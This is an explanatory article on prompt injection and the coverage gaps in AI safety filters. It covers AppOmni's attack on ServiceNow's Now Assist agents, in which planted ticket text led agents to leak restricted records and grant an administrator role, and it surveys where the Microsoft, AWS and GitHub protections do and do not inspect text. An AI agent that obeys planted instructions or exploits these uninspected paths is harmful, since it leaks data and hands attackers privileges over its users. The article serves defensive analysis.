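# False assurance from AI safety settings: when a protection is switched on but the threat has changed

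## What a safety setting promises and how the promise can fail

A safety setting is a named protection in an AI product that a user or administrator can switch on or off. Some products have a single switch labelled "prompt injection protection", while others have several filters. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, for example, lists separate filters for prompt injection, hate speech, sensitive data and malicious links. Whoever turns a setting on must decide how far to rely on it, and its name is usually the first information they have.

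A safety setting's name is in effect a promise that the setting will block a certain kind of attack. That promise can fail even when the software works as designed, because an attack may arrive by a route the software doesn't inspect.

### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. By itself it produces only text. A tool is a function that the surrounding software lets the model call, for instance to search the web, read a mailbox or change a database record. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, uses the output to choose and call a function, and feeds the result into the next prompt. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, include the agent's permissions in the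 definition. They point out that permissions have little to do with ability, since a strong model may have no authority to act while a weak one holds broad credentials.

The model works from a single stretch of text, the context window, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page that a tool has fetched. Prompt injection is text that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's.

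Programmers encountered a related problem in databases nearly thirty years ago. A website would build a database command by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the language that databases execute, so a visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. The fix was the parameterised query, which keeps the command and the input apart so that the database never treats the input as a command. NIST traces prompt injection to a similar flaw, since applications do not give the model data and instructions in separate channels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, accepts the resemblance but thinks it misleads people because the fix does not carry over. Databases handle commands and values differently, but a model only predicts the next token, so a parameterised query would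 have nothing to separate.

Developers label each stretch of text as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how those labels affect a model's internal activity. The researchers trained classifiers on that activity while the model read identical passages under different labels, so the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. With the correct labels, the classifiers identified those passages as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The figure was 83% with no labels and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words, which shows that the style of the text outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts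 to make an agent leak data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the model's confusion about the source of text was weakest and 70% of the time where it was strongest.

A model converts every token into a list of numbers, using the same conversion for instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such a model cannot perfectly prevent prompt injection unless its architecture enforces a separation between the two. David C reaches a similar view without a formal proof. He advises developers to use ordinary, non-AI rules to limit what the system can do, and to be wary of any product whose seller claims that it can "stop" prompt injection. If he is right, a seller can honestly claim only that a filter makes prompt injection less likely to succeed in the text it reads.

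### Four kinds of injection

Direct injection comes from the user. For example, a customer of an online shop types a message designed to make the shop's assistant ignore its refund rules and approve a refund.

In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the assistant will read for somebody else, rather than talking to the assistant directly. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV, which a recruiter's software then passes to a model for scoring. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless version built around an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge, but one version of the file also contained a problem that was invisible to readers and could be picked up by software extracting the text. Howard's team asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answers.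 Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway.

Criminals now use prompt injection too. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. NIST notes that the victim is often the assistant's own user. *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, by the browser company Brave, describes an example. Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla service that browses the web for agents, to summarise a page, and hidden text on the page led the agent to send the conversation history to a server Brave controlled. Mozilla fixed the fault before Brave published.

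Second-order injection is a form of indirect injection in which an AI assistant follows planted instructions later, while working for someone with more access than the person who wrote them. Suppose a hotel guest types instructions into the "special requests" box of a booking form. The next morning, the manager's AI assistant goes through the bookings and follows the guest's instructions, using the manager's access to other guests' details that the guest could not have opened. AppOmni, a company that secures business software, reported an attack of this type on ServiceNow's workplace software that succeeded with the product's prompt injection protection on.

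Agent-relayed injection needs at least two agents. A family's travel planner might use one agent to research hotels and another to pay for them. The research agent reads a doctored hotel page, then asks the payment agent to send an extra deposit to a stranger's account. To the payment agent, this looks like a normal task from its usual source. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), subordinate agents carry out a coordinating agent's instructions without checking them independently. The compromised agent passes the attacker's instructions along in its usual messages, so the attacker does not need to break into the channel between agents.

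One attack can belong to several of these categories. For example, an attack stored in a booking note is second-order when the manager's assistant reads it, and also becomes agent-relayed when that assistant hands the job to another agent.

### False assurance as a gap between sets

A path is a route by which outside text can reach a model and lead to an action or a leak. Brave suggests looking for paths in a product by asking whether the system combines trusted instructions with untrusted content in a shared context window. The answer doesn't depend on where the model runs. Brave tested Cotypist, an autocomplete program that runs entirely on the user's computer, and found that text in a local document could steer its suggestions and bring up the user's credentials.

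Three sets describe how well a setting fits a deployment:

- E is the set of paths that are open in the deployment.
- C is the setting's coverage, meaning the paths that it inspects or blocks.
- P is the perceived coverage, meaning the paths that users or administrators believe it deals with.

False assurance is the part of E that lies in P but not in C. In set notation:

F = (E ∩ P) \ C

Suppose a small lettings agency uses an AI office assistant that reads staff chat, tenants' emails, web pages, repair requests that tenants submit through an online form, and messages from a separate bookkeeping agent. The assistant's prompt injection setting inspects only the staff chat and the emails. The office manager has switched it on and assumes it also inspects web pages and repair requests. She has not thought about the bookkeeping agent.

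| Path | Open (E) | Covered (C) | Believed covered (P) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Belief is correct |
| Tenants' emails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Belief is correct |
| Web pages | Yes | No | Yes | False assurance |
| Stored repair requests | Yes | No | Yes | False assurance |
| Bookkeeping agent's messages | Yes | No | No | Open, with no false belief |

Three paths are unprotected, and two of them carry false assurance. The manager wrongly believes that web pages and repair requests are covered, so she has already crossed them off her list. The bookkeeping path may be just as dangerous, but she has no mistaken belief about it and might still look into it.

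F therefore measures a mistake and is a poor guide to the total danger. If the vendor extends the filter to web pages, F shrinks and the agency is safer. If the manager reads the documentation and learns that the setting ignores repair requests, F shrinks by the same amount, but the agency is no safer unless she acts on what she learned, perhaps by taking away the assistant's power to send email while it works through the requests. False assurance is also a narrower complaint than security theatre, the usual name for measures that reassure people more than they protect them, because the agency's filter may work very well on chat and email.

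### Three failures that look the same

Suppose an attack succeeds and the administrator checks the settings page. The protection was on. That fact is compatible with three quite different faults.

The filter may have read the text and classified it as harmless. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists missed attacks and false alarms as standard weaknesses of input filters, and reducing one tends to increase the other. Administrators of Model Armor set this balance with a confidence threshold. At "High", the filter flags only near-certain violations, while at "Low and above" it flags even the slightest hint of one and also blocks a lot of harmless text. Google Cloud advises customers to start prompt injection detection at "High" or "Medium and above" to limit false alarms. This is reasonable advice for a working office, but customers who follow it accept that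 the filter will miss some attacks.

In other cases the text never passes through the filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates this fault from misjudgement. It tested filters for harmful requests rather than for injection, but the same distinction applies. One text-only filter blocked all 100 plainly written harmful requests and another blocked 81, but neither blocked any when the same words were presented as images. To check whether the filters were misjudging the images, the researchers also sent 200 harmless requests as images, and the filters blocked none of those either. The output never varied because no image reached the filters, which the paper calls "blindness rather than inaccuracy", so adjusting the threshold would have made no difference. A filter built to read images as well as text blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests in either form.

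This fault can go unnoticed for a long time because the model may refuse harmful requests on its own. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a system with a text-only filter refused 91 of 100 harmful requests that arrived as images. None of the 91 refusals came from the filter, but to an outside observer the protection would have seemed to work.

The remaining possibility is that the filter detected the attack, logged it and let it through. Model Armor's "Inspect only" mode does this, and Google Cloud recommends it as a starting point for testing. The user gets a response as if nothing had been detected, and the mode provides no useful information unless the customer has also enabled logging. Even a "block" verdict may need other software to enforce it. According to Google Cloud, when a developer connects to Model Armor through its programming interface, the service only detects and reports,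 and the developer's own application has to do the blocking.

It can be hard to tell whether a safety setting blocks attacks or only logs them. Two copies of ServiceNow's *Configure prompt injection attack protection*, both dated 12 March 2026, differ on the default. In the copy with German menus, protection is on by default but only logs attempts, and blocking has to be selected separately. The English copy lists "block and log" as the default action and exempts two groups of AI functions from default detection. An administrator would have to open the setting and check the selected action to know which description applies.

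Of these faults, only uninspected text is false assurance as the formula defines it. C includes every path the filter inspects, so misjudged attacks and attacks that are only logged both arrive on paths inside C. An administrator who knows that a path is covered knows that the filter inspects it, but not how often the filter judges correctly or what happens when it does. Each fault also has a different repair. Misjudgement can be reduced with a better filter or a different threshold, and uninspected text can be addressed by extending the filter to cover it. Log-only detection can be fixed by changing the mode or having someone read the log.

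### When the threat model shifts

A threat model is a statement of the attackers, entry points and harms a protection is meant to handle, and of its designers' assumptions. The lettings agency's setting may have had a good one. Suppose that in its first year the assistant could read only staff chat and tenants' emails. E and C were then the same two paths, the manager's belief was accurate, and F was empty. Over the following year the agency turned on web browsing, connected the repair form and added the bookkeeping agent. E grew from two paths to five while C stayed at two. The switch was still on under the same name, so the manager kept trusting it, now for four paths. False assurance rose from zero paths to two, although nobody had changed the setting and the filter worked as well as before.

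A threat model shifts in this way whenever E grows while the setting and its name stay the same. There is reason to expect this often. Zhu and Cai reviewed research and technical specifications up to the end of August 2026. The evidence that agents' range of action had expanded was stronger than the evidence that anyone could reliably authorise, verify or reverse their actions. They describe this as an imbalance in the evidence they examined, not a measured law, and they did not study what any particular setting covers. Still, each new tool or data source can add a path to E as soon as a customer connects it, while C grows only if somebody extends the filter.

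## An attack that worked with ServiceNow's protection switched on

ServiceNow makes software that organisations use to run internal services such as IT help desks and HR requests. Its AI features, sold as Now Assist, include agents that can read tickets, change records and send emails. In November 2025 AppOmni published tests run by Aaron Costello, then its chief of security research. In these tests, planted text made the agents act for an attacker while ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on. ServiceNow told Costello that the agents had behaved as intended.

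### How one agent finds another

The attack depended on a feature called agent discovery. It lets a Now Assist agent that cannot finish a request get help from another agent, even if nobody has placed the two in the same workflow. Agent discovery relies on two background components. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't realise these components exist.

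Discovery requires three things, and the default settings supplied all of them:

- The language model must support discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model, which was the default, or one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. ServiceNow grouped agents into one team automatically when a customer deployed them to the same chat channel.
- Each agent must be marked as discoverable. ServiceNow applied that mark by default when a customer published an agent.

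Suppose a company publishes a ticket-sorting agent in January and a record-editing agent in March, both to the same chat window. From March, the first agent can pass work to the second, even though nobody at the company decided to connect them. The prompt injection setting stays the same.

Teams could keep agents separate, because the Orchestrator can only find discoverable agents in the team attached to the channel where the conversation began. By default, however, all the agents in a channel are in the same team, so teams do not separate them.

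### One person's text, another person's access

Costello tested two agents that come with the product. One reads and categorises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and update many kinds of record. He also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. That user filed a ticket containing planted instructions. When an administrator later set the first agent to work on the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket to a place where the ordinary user could read them.

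ServiceNow's access rules had stopped the ordinary user from opening the restricted ticket directly. They did not stop the agents, because a Now Assist agent normally runs with the privileges of whoever started the interaction, a point AppOmni calls critical. The administrator who started this one could read the restricted ticket and update the other, so the agents could too. The system did not take into account that the instructions came from someone with far less access.

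In other tests, planted text led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the customer had enabled outgoing email, Costello could also have the contents of records emailed outside the organisation. The possible damage depends on which tools the team's agents have between them. The attack was second-order and agent-relayed.

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) describes two options for setting an agent's privileges. Under the default, "dynamic user", the agent inherits the roles of the person who invokes it. Under the alternative, "AI user", it has an identity with fixed roles that may exceed that person's own. The default is sensible because it limits a powerful agent to a junior clerk's access when the clerk starts it. But it doesn't impose that limit when an administrator starts the agent, even if the clerk wrote the text the agent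 reads.

ServiceNow has a control for this. *Implement access control in AI agents* (2026) describes "role filtering", which lets an agent's builder limit which of the user's roles the agent inherits, for example when highly privileged people invoke agents that should not run with high privileges. The page dated September 2025 includes an earlier version, "role masking". In Costello's test, a ticket-sorting agent restricted in this way might have been unable to open the restricted ticket. The record-editing agent would have needed its own restriction, since each agent has its own identity settings.

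### ServiceNow's reply and AppOmni's advice

After Costello reported the behaviour, ServiceNow's security staff confirmed that it was intended and updated the documentation inside the product. AppOmni does not say which page or wording changed, but The Hacker News reported that the update explained the risks of these configurations more clearly. Both paraphrase ServiceNow's reply without quoting it.

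ServiceNow treated another of AppOmni's findings as a defect to patch, whereas it had explained agent discovery as a design choice. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* describes a bug, found in October 2025, that could have let someone without an account impersonate a legitimate user. ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October and had no evidence that anyone had exploited the bug beforehand. A customer who installed every update would have been protected from this bug but still exposed to the agent discovery problem.

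AppOmni recommends running powerful tools in supervised mode, so that a person reviews each action before it happens. Its attacks succeeded only when tools ran fully autonomously. It also warns against turning on a system property that makes supervised tools run autonomously. ServiceNow (2025) lists this property as off by default, so most customers only need to leave it off.

The other structural advice is to split agents into separate teams, each with only those needed for one kind of task. Planted text could still mislead the ticket-sorting agent, but that agent could no longer recruit one that edits records. AppOmni acknowledges that some risk would remain, limited to what the agents in the smaller team can do. Supervision covers more cases because it also applies within a team, but it relies on the reviewer noticing that a routine-looking action is wrong.

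AppOmni's last recommendation is to monitor what agents do, and it sells a product for this, AgentGuard. Costello built it, and the article promotes it throughout without giving any test results. AppOmni therefore has a commercial reason to emphasise the weakness of ServiceNow's built-in protection. The main finding is easier to trust because ServiceNow accepted in its reply that its agents work this way. Other claims have only AppOmni as their source. The article gives no success rate, no number of attempts and no sign that an attacker had used the method on a real customer. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes the disclosure as risk research and not an incident in its *AI Agents* entry on ServiceNow. Its compilers found no third-party testing of ServiceNow's agents.

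### What ServiceNow told customers about the protection

The setting Costello left on is part of Now Assist Guardian, a group of filters for offensive content, prompt injection and sensitive topics. By July 2026, ServiceNow was calling the filters AI Guardian (ServiceNow, *Use AI Guardian features in AI Admin Center*, 2026).

A ServiceNow settings page dated 31 July 2025 describes a toggle for detection. When it is on, Guardian logs attempted attacks "across all generative AI applications and features", and administrators can also choose to have it block the AI's response. ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026), an overview dated 12 March 2026, describes the same broad scope, with logging by default and blocking optional, and warns that Guardian may miss some attempts.

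ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2025), an overview dated 31 July 2025, already contains both the warning and the statement about scope, which suggests that AppOmni's disclosure did not prompt the warning. However, the dates are a poor guide to when ServiceNow wrote a particular sentence. The copy of ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian* (2026) on its Portuguese-language site has the same March date as the English overview and includes the warning, but it lacks the sentence about covering all applications. Nothing in these pages links a particular change of wording to the disclosure.

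ServiceNow's other pages are also inconsistent about the default action, like the two copies of its settings page. Ashley Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, wrote in a question-and-answer page for customers that Guardian only logs prompt injection unless an administrator chooses blocking, which matches the March overview. But ServiceNow's *Configuring a Guardrail Service Provider* (2026), dated a month before that overview, simply describes the default guardrails as ones that "block prompt injection attacks".

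Customers had a practical reason to start with logging. Snyder explains that filters sometimes block harmless output and encourages customers to test them with a small group first. ServiceNow's *Configure security controls* (2026) likewise advises customers to log before they block, so they can see how their agents normally interact. A customer who followed this advice would have the protection switched on for some time before it blocked anything.

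The phrase "all generative AI applications and features" has exceptions on other pages:

- As of the last quarter of 2025, Snyder writes, the guardrails did not apply to custom skills that customers built with ServiceNow's Skill Kit. (A skill is a single AI function, such as summarising a ticket.)
- The two groups that ServiceNow's English settings page exempts by default are custom skills and Platform skills, which administrators can configure themselves.
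- Guardian does not check tools that run through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services, unless an administrator changes a property that ServiceNow lists as off by default.
- Agents from other companies have a property of their own, which ServiceNow's *Enable Guardian for External Agents* (2026) tells administrators to leave unset or set to true.

An administrator who read only the overview could reasonably believe that the main switch dealt with all of these. *Configure security controls* lists enabling Guardian for AI agents as a separate step, to protect workflows from harmful content in "human-agent messages". ServiceNow's *Enable Now Assist Guardian for AI agents* (2026) is mostly about offensive messages from human support staff, and for prompt injection it refers the administrator back to the general setting. Neither page discusses a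 ticket that one person writes and another person's agent later reads, or a task that one agent passes to another.

### Why the protection did not stop the attack

AppOmni states that the protection was enabled throughout the tests, but not whether Guardian was set to block or only to log, or whether it flagged the planted text. Those two facts would distinguish between the faults described earlier: a filter that detects an attack but lets it through, one that classifies it as harmless, and one that never checks it.

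Log-only mode could explain the whole result. If Costello kept the default that Snyder describes, Guardian could have detected the planted text, added a log entry and let the agents continue. Administrators can export the log as a spreadsheet file, so checking for that entry would have been simple.

Blocking might have stopped the attack, but ServiceNow's descriptions leave some doubt. According to Snyder, Guardian checks the input while the main model processes it, and blocking then keeps the output from the user. That is enough for a summary, which does no harm if nobody sees it, but an agent can do harm by changing a record even if nobody reads its reply. In ServiceNow's June 2026 instructions for agents, Guardian stops a workflow after finding an offensive message at the first step, and the company says the prompt injection setting is designed to block the conversation. ServiceNow does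 not explain what happens to an action already under way if Guardian finds planted text later in the workflow.

It is less likely that Guardian never received the text. ServiceNow's overview says Guardian evaluates both the requests sent to language models and their responses. An agent that reads a ticket has to send the ticket's text to a model, so Guardian should have received it. The known exceptions don't seem to apply, since Costello used agents supplied with the product and AppOmni mentions no outside tools. However, a 2026 article by a ServiceNow employee, MdKamranA, in *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian* says each Now Assist service can now exclude text it treats as irrelevant from Guardian's evaluation, which reduces false alarms. MdKamranA doesn't give examples of excluded text, and it is unclear whether the feature existed in November 2025.

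Guardian may also have read the text and judged it harmless. ServiceNow trained its detector on techniques such as role-playing, repetition, persuasion and instructions to ignore other instructions. Copying information between records is ordinary work in a ticketing system. It was an attack here because the person who wrote the instruction had no right to see the information, and the wording of a ticket doesn't show what its author is allowed to see.

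The newer version of Guardian that MdKamranA describes uses two models. A fast one, from Virtue AI, scans all incoming text. If it flags something, a larger model checks the decision and can overrule it. This should reduce false alarms, but the larger model checks only flagged text, so it cannot catch what the first one missed. MdKamranA lists a different kind of check among ServiceNow's plans. If someone tells an agent that a manager has approved a $10,000 reimbursement, Guardian would look for the approval in the workflow system before letting the request through. A similar check on whether a ticket's author is allowed to see the requested record would address the mismatch that Costello used, though MdKamranA does not mention that case.

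There are no public figures for estimating how often Guardian misses an attack. MdKamranA reports that ServiceNow tests it on short attacks, complex ones and text in several languages, but gives no scores. Snyder directs readers to the model card, a document describing the models, for measures such as recall (the share of real attacks that a detector catches). ServiceNow's *Now Assist Guardian Model Card* names the two models and lists "Comprehensive Coverage" among the first one's strengths, but contains no recall figure or other test result.

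Without the missing facts, we also can't tell whether this was false assurance in the strict sense, which requires that Guardian never inspected the ticket and that the administrator believed it did. In the log-only case, the administrator could still have been badly mistaken if they took "protection" to mean that Guardian would stop an attack.

### Misconfigured by customers or unsafe as supplied

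AppOmni writes that "controllable configurations" made the attack possible, and it presents the case as a warning about misconfiguration. This is compatible with ServiceNow's position. *Agentic AI security and governance* (ServiceNow, 2026) tells customers that agents operate securely "within the boundaries you define". Customers could divide their agents into teams, narrow the roles that agents inherit, and require approval for sensitive actions. They also know things that ServiceNow cannot, such as which records are confidential and which agents need to work together. Turning discovery off for everyone would take away a feature that some customers bought the product to use.

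This is hard to call misconfiguration, because a customer could end up with it without configuring anything. Costello told The Hacker News that the behaviour follows from "certain default configuration options" and that the settings are easy to overlook. ServiceNow had chosen the defaults for all three discovery conditions and for the agent's identity. An administrator who wanted to avoid the result had to know that discovery existed, find out that the agents shared a team, and understand that a ticket's author could influence an agent running with an administrator's access. Meanwhile, the administrator could see that the switch for prompt injection protection was on.

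Responsibility for the autonomous tools is harder to assign. The attack needed them, and the property that forces every tool to run autonomously is off by default. AppOmni does not say whether ServiceNow supplied the tools in its test as autonomous or Costello set them that way. If ServiceNow did, the default settings provided nearly everything the attack needed. If Costello did, a customer would have to make the same change for the attack to work, and the case for misconfiguration is much stronger.

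The evidence suggests that the default discovery settings were unsafe, at least for teams that include an agent able to edit records or send email. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended, which means the software had not malfunctioned, but not that administrators understood what they had turned on. Changing a default also protects customers who never read the documentation, which a clearer explanation cannot do.

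ServiceNow has since tightened a related default. According to its September 2026 page on access control, nobody can invoke an agent or agentic workflow on new installations of the Australia release until an administrator has set rules for who may use it. Existing customers who upgrade have to opt in. The change would not have prevented Costello's attack, because the person who started the agent was an administrator authorized to use it. Supervised mode is also still optional. According to ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (2026), also from September, the builder can select it when creating a tool, and ServiceNow suggests it for sensitive or critical actions.

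## Where a filter looks and what it does not see

ServiceNow's public pages don't make clear which text Guardian reads before an agent acts. Microsoft, Amazon and GitHub publish enough detail about their own protections to work out which attacks each one might catch. That depends mostly on where in the agent's work the check runs.

### One request and seven places to check it

Suppose a school secretary asks an AI assistant to book a coach for a museum trip and email the parents the pickup time. The assistant looks up the school's trip policy, reads a coach company's web page, asks a separate payments agent to pay the deposit, sends the emails and tells the secretary what it has done. A developer could put a filter at seven points: the user's message, retrieved documents, tool results, the arguments of tool calls, messages between agents, the final answer and outgoing network traffic.

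A filter on the user's message can catch direct injection. In an indirect injection, the secretary's message is harmless, so the filter correctly lets it through. The filter runs before the assistant opens the coach company's page, so it does not check the text there.

Retrieved documents, such as the trip policy, usually enter the prompt before the model runs. A filter can search them for text that seems aimed at the model, but it needs a way to identify which part of the prompt is a document. The search is also difficult because ordinary documents are full of instructions. A line telling staff to send the passenger list to the coach company could be a real school rule or an attacker's addition, and the wording might be identical.

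Tool results arrive while the assistant is already working. Microsoft (2025) notes that the data a tool returns can contain an injection, and that even a plain text file can carry one. A single request can involve dozens of results, and a filter has to read each one as it comes in. The model also reads a description of what each tool does. Microsoft (2026) warns that under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a change to a tool's description can redirect an agent as effectively as a change to the developer's own instructions. A filter that reads only the results would miss that change.

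The arguments of a tool call are the details that the model fills in, such as an email's recipients and text. An email that sends pupils' medical details to an address outside the parents' list looks wrong however the attacker's words reached the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* that unless a developer adds a check here, the tool runs with whatever arguments the model fills in. Even with a check, an attack can be hard to spot because each step can look normal. Microsoft (2026) describes a case in which the tool was approved, the database query ran with the analyst's own permissions, and the data went to a server already on the list of permitted destinations.

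Messages between agents are harder to judge, because an injected task looks like an ordinary one. A filter might recognise attack text that the first agent copied word for word. If the agent rephrases the text, the filter would need to know where the task came from. AWS says guardrails around each agent's model do not inspect the data that agents exchange through tools.

A filter on the final answer can remove personal data or offensive text before the secretary sees it, but by then the emails have gone out and the deposit has been paid. Output blocking in Now Assist Guardian has the same limitation.

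A control on outgoing network traffic can block connections to unknown addresses, whatever led the agent to attempt them. It would stop an upload to a stranger's server, but not a misleading email sent through the school's own mail service or a change to a record that stays within the school's systems.

Checking everything is possible but slow. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each inspection point. If an agent makes ten tool calls and a filter checks both the arguments and the result of each, one after another, the user waits an extra one to two seconds. Microsoft advises developers of busy applications to start with only the essential controls, so they must decide which points are essential.

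### Microsoft checks users and documents separately

Prompt Shields, part of Microsoft's Foundry platform for building AI applications, consist of two checks. The check for user prompt attacks looks in the user's input for attempts to get round the system's rules, for example by asking the model to play a character who has none. The check for document attacks looks for instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other third-party content. It can run on the user's input, which may include documents, and on tool responses.

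The default policies that Microsoft lists for text models cover user prompt injection but not document attacks, and its setup instructions describe detection of indirect attacks as optional. So a school that deployed a model and changed nothing would apparently have a check on what the secretary types, but no dedicated check on the trip policy or the coach company's page.

Switching on the document check, which is meant to detect indirect attacks, may not be enough. When an application calls a model directly, Microsoft tells the developer to put markers around any document in the prompt, which makes the check available for that text. If the developer pastes an email into the latest user message without markers, the user check may read it, but that check is meant to detect a different kind of attack.

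Agents have two further inspection points, tool calls and tool responses. According to Microsoft, both are still in preview, and Foundry's guardrails work only for agents built in its own Agent Service. The guardrails do not cover other agents, even those the customer has registered in Foundry's control panel.

A guardrail is a named set of checks, and one assigned to an agent completely replaces the guardrail on the model the agent uses. Suppose a school's IT manager turns on the document check for a model, and a colleague later gives an agent on that model a custom guardrail without that check. The agent then runs without the document check, even though the model's settings still include it. If the colleague had assigned no guardrail, the agent would have inherited the model's.

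Spotlighting is an extra option under the document check. It rewrites the document in base-64, an encoding made up of letters, digits and a few symbols, to signal to the model that this text deserves less trust than instructions from the user and developer. Unlike a filter, it does not try to detect attacks. Spotlighting is off by default, and Microsoft lists several drawbacks that might explain why. The encoded text is longer, so it costs more to process and can push a large document over the size limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its reply, which could confuse the user.

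Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether spotlighting works for agents. In the guided setup, Microsoft asks whether the agent calls external tools and, if so, enables spotlighting to guard against injection through tool outputs. But according to the overview, agents do not support spotlighting, and the control has no effect on them. One page may be out of date. If the overview is right, an administrator could answer every setup question correctly and approve the recommended spotlighting, which would do nothing for that agent.

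### Amazon reads the text that developers tag

Bedrock is AWS's service for running AI models, and Guardrails is its set of filters. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that the filters first evaluate the input. If they find a violation, the application gets a prepared message instead of the model's answer. Otherwise, the filters then evaluate the answer.

One filter deals with "prompt attacks", which AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines as user prompts that try to bypass the model's safety training, override the developer's instructions or extract confidential information. This definition covers direct prompt injection, where the attack comes from the user, but leaves out indirect injection.

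Developers choose what the filter checks by placing input tags around parts of the prompt. The tags show which text came from the user, which matters because a developer's instruction such as "you are a banking assistant" looks much like a user's attempt to give the model a new role. Tags also reduce cost and delay because the filter processes less text. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives the example of an application that searches trusted documentation, where the developer might tag only the user's question and leave the search results unchecked. That is reasonable as long as attackers can't edit the documentation.

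InvokeModel is one of the two main ways for an application to call a model on Bedrock. If a prompt sent this way contains no tags, most filters check the whole prompt, but the prompt attack filter skips it. A developer who forgot the tags could test the guardrail with an offensive message, see the hate speech filter block it, and reasonably conclude that the guardrail was working. The prompt attack filter would still appear in the settings but would miss every injection.

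The other main method, Converse, uses content blocks instead of tags and behaves the opposite way. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says that the guardrail examines all the messages if none contains a marked block, but evaluates only marked blocks once the developer marks one. (In a later example on the same page, a word filter reads unmarked text, so the rule seems to have exceptions.) A developer who marked the latest user message to save money could therefore unintentionally exclude older messages from inspection.

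Neither choice extends the guardrail to tools. According to a table in AWS's documentation for Converse, none of the guardrail's filters evaluate tool results, tool definitions or the arguments that the model generates for tool calls. In the school's case, the guardrail would check the secretary's request and the assistant's written answer, but not the coach company's page that the tool returned or the email and address in the assistant's tool call.

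In *Prompt injection security*, AWS takes responsibility for its infrastructure and the Bedrock service, but makes customers responsible for preventing prompt injection. It compares this to its database services, where AWS supplies a secure database and customers protect their own applications against SQL injection.

A good argument for this position is that only the customer knows which documents strangers can edit, which tools the agent can use and how much damage they could do. But the comparison makes the customer's job sound easier than it is because, as David C pointed out, the database fix does not work for language models. AWS's best practices still include parameterised queries and removing special characters from user input. Microsoft points out that plain text is enough for an injection, which suggests that removing characters will not achieve much. For agents, AWS also recommends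 having a model first check whether the user's input is safe, but because this check looks at the user's input, it has the same blind spot as a filter on the user's message.

AWS does supply parts for customers who want to check more:

- Its security blog shows developers how to add checks before the model runs, before each tool call and after each tool result.
- AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a service in June that can check text at any step of an agent's work, with prompt injection as a separate category. It never blocks anything. As AWS's *Concepts* explains, it returns scores, and the customer's application decides what to do with them.
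- AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), published a day later, describes checks at a gateway between an agent and its tools, other agents and models. Because they run outside the agent's code, they apply however autonomous the agent is, though only to calls that go through the gateway.

The code on the security blog evaluates tool results under the guardrail's output rules, but the programming settings that AWS lists for the prompt attack filter all concern input. Developers who copy the code should check whether that filter also runs on output. If it does not, the code would scan a web page for hate speech and personal data but not for injected instructions.

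A newer feature addresses the judging of text in isolation. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026) reported that on 29 November AWS announced checks that take into account the developer's instructions and earlier parts of the conversation. Before a tool call, an application can use the result to stop the call, ask the user to confirm it or just log it. Only selected customers have access, and the announcement includes no data on how well the checks work.

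### GitHub's firewall looks at addresses

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes and changes software on GitHub's servers, then submits its changes as a pull request for people to review. It can run commands and download other people's code, so an injected instruction could lead it to send private code to an outsider. GitHub limits this risk with a firewall that restricts the agent's internet access. The firewall doesn't read the text that goes into the model or try to recognise injections.

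The firewall is on by default, along with a recommended list of permitted addresses. These include sources of common software packages and the sites that supply web browsers for testing. The agent can also always reach the GitHub services it needs. If it tries to connect to any other address, the firewall blocks the request and GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, where the reviewer can see it alongside the proposed code. The warning shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

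The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs typed commands on the machine. An MCP server is a separate program that offers the agent tools, such as searching an issue tracker or posting a message. The firewall does not control the server's connections because the Bash tool did not start it. A server on another company's machine is also outside the GitHub Actions environment, the only place where the firewall operates. If planted text led the agent to give away a password, the firewall would block a command that sent it to an unknown address, but a messaging tool on an MCP server could still post it.

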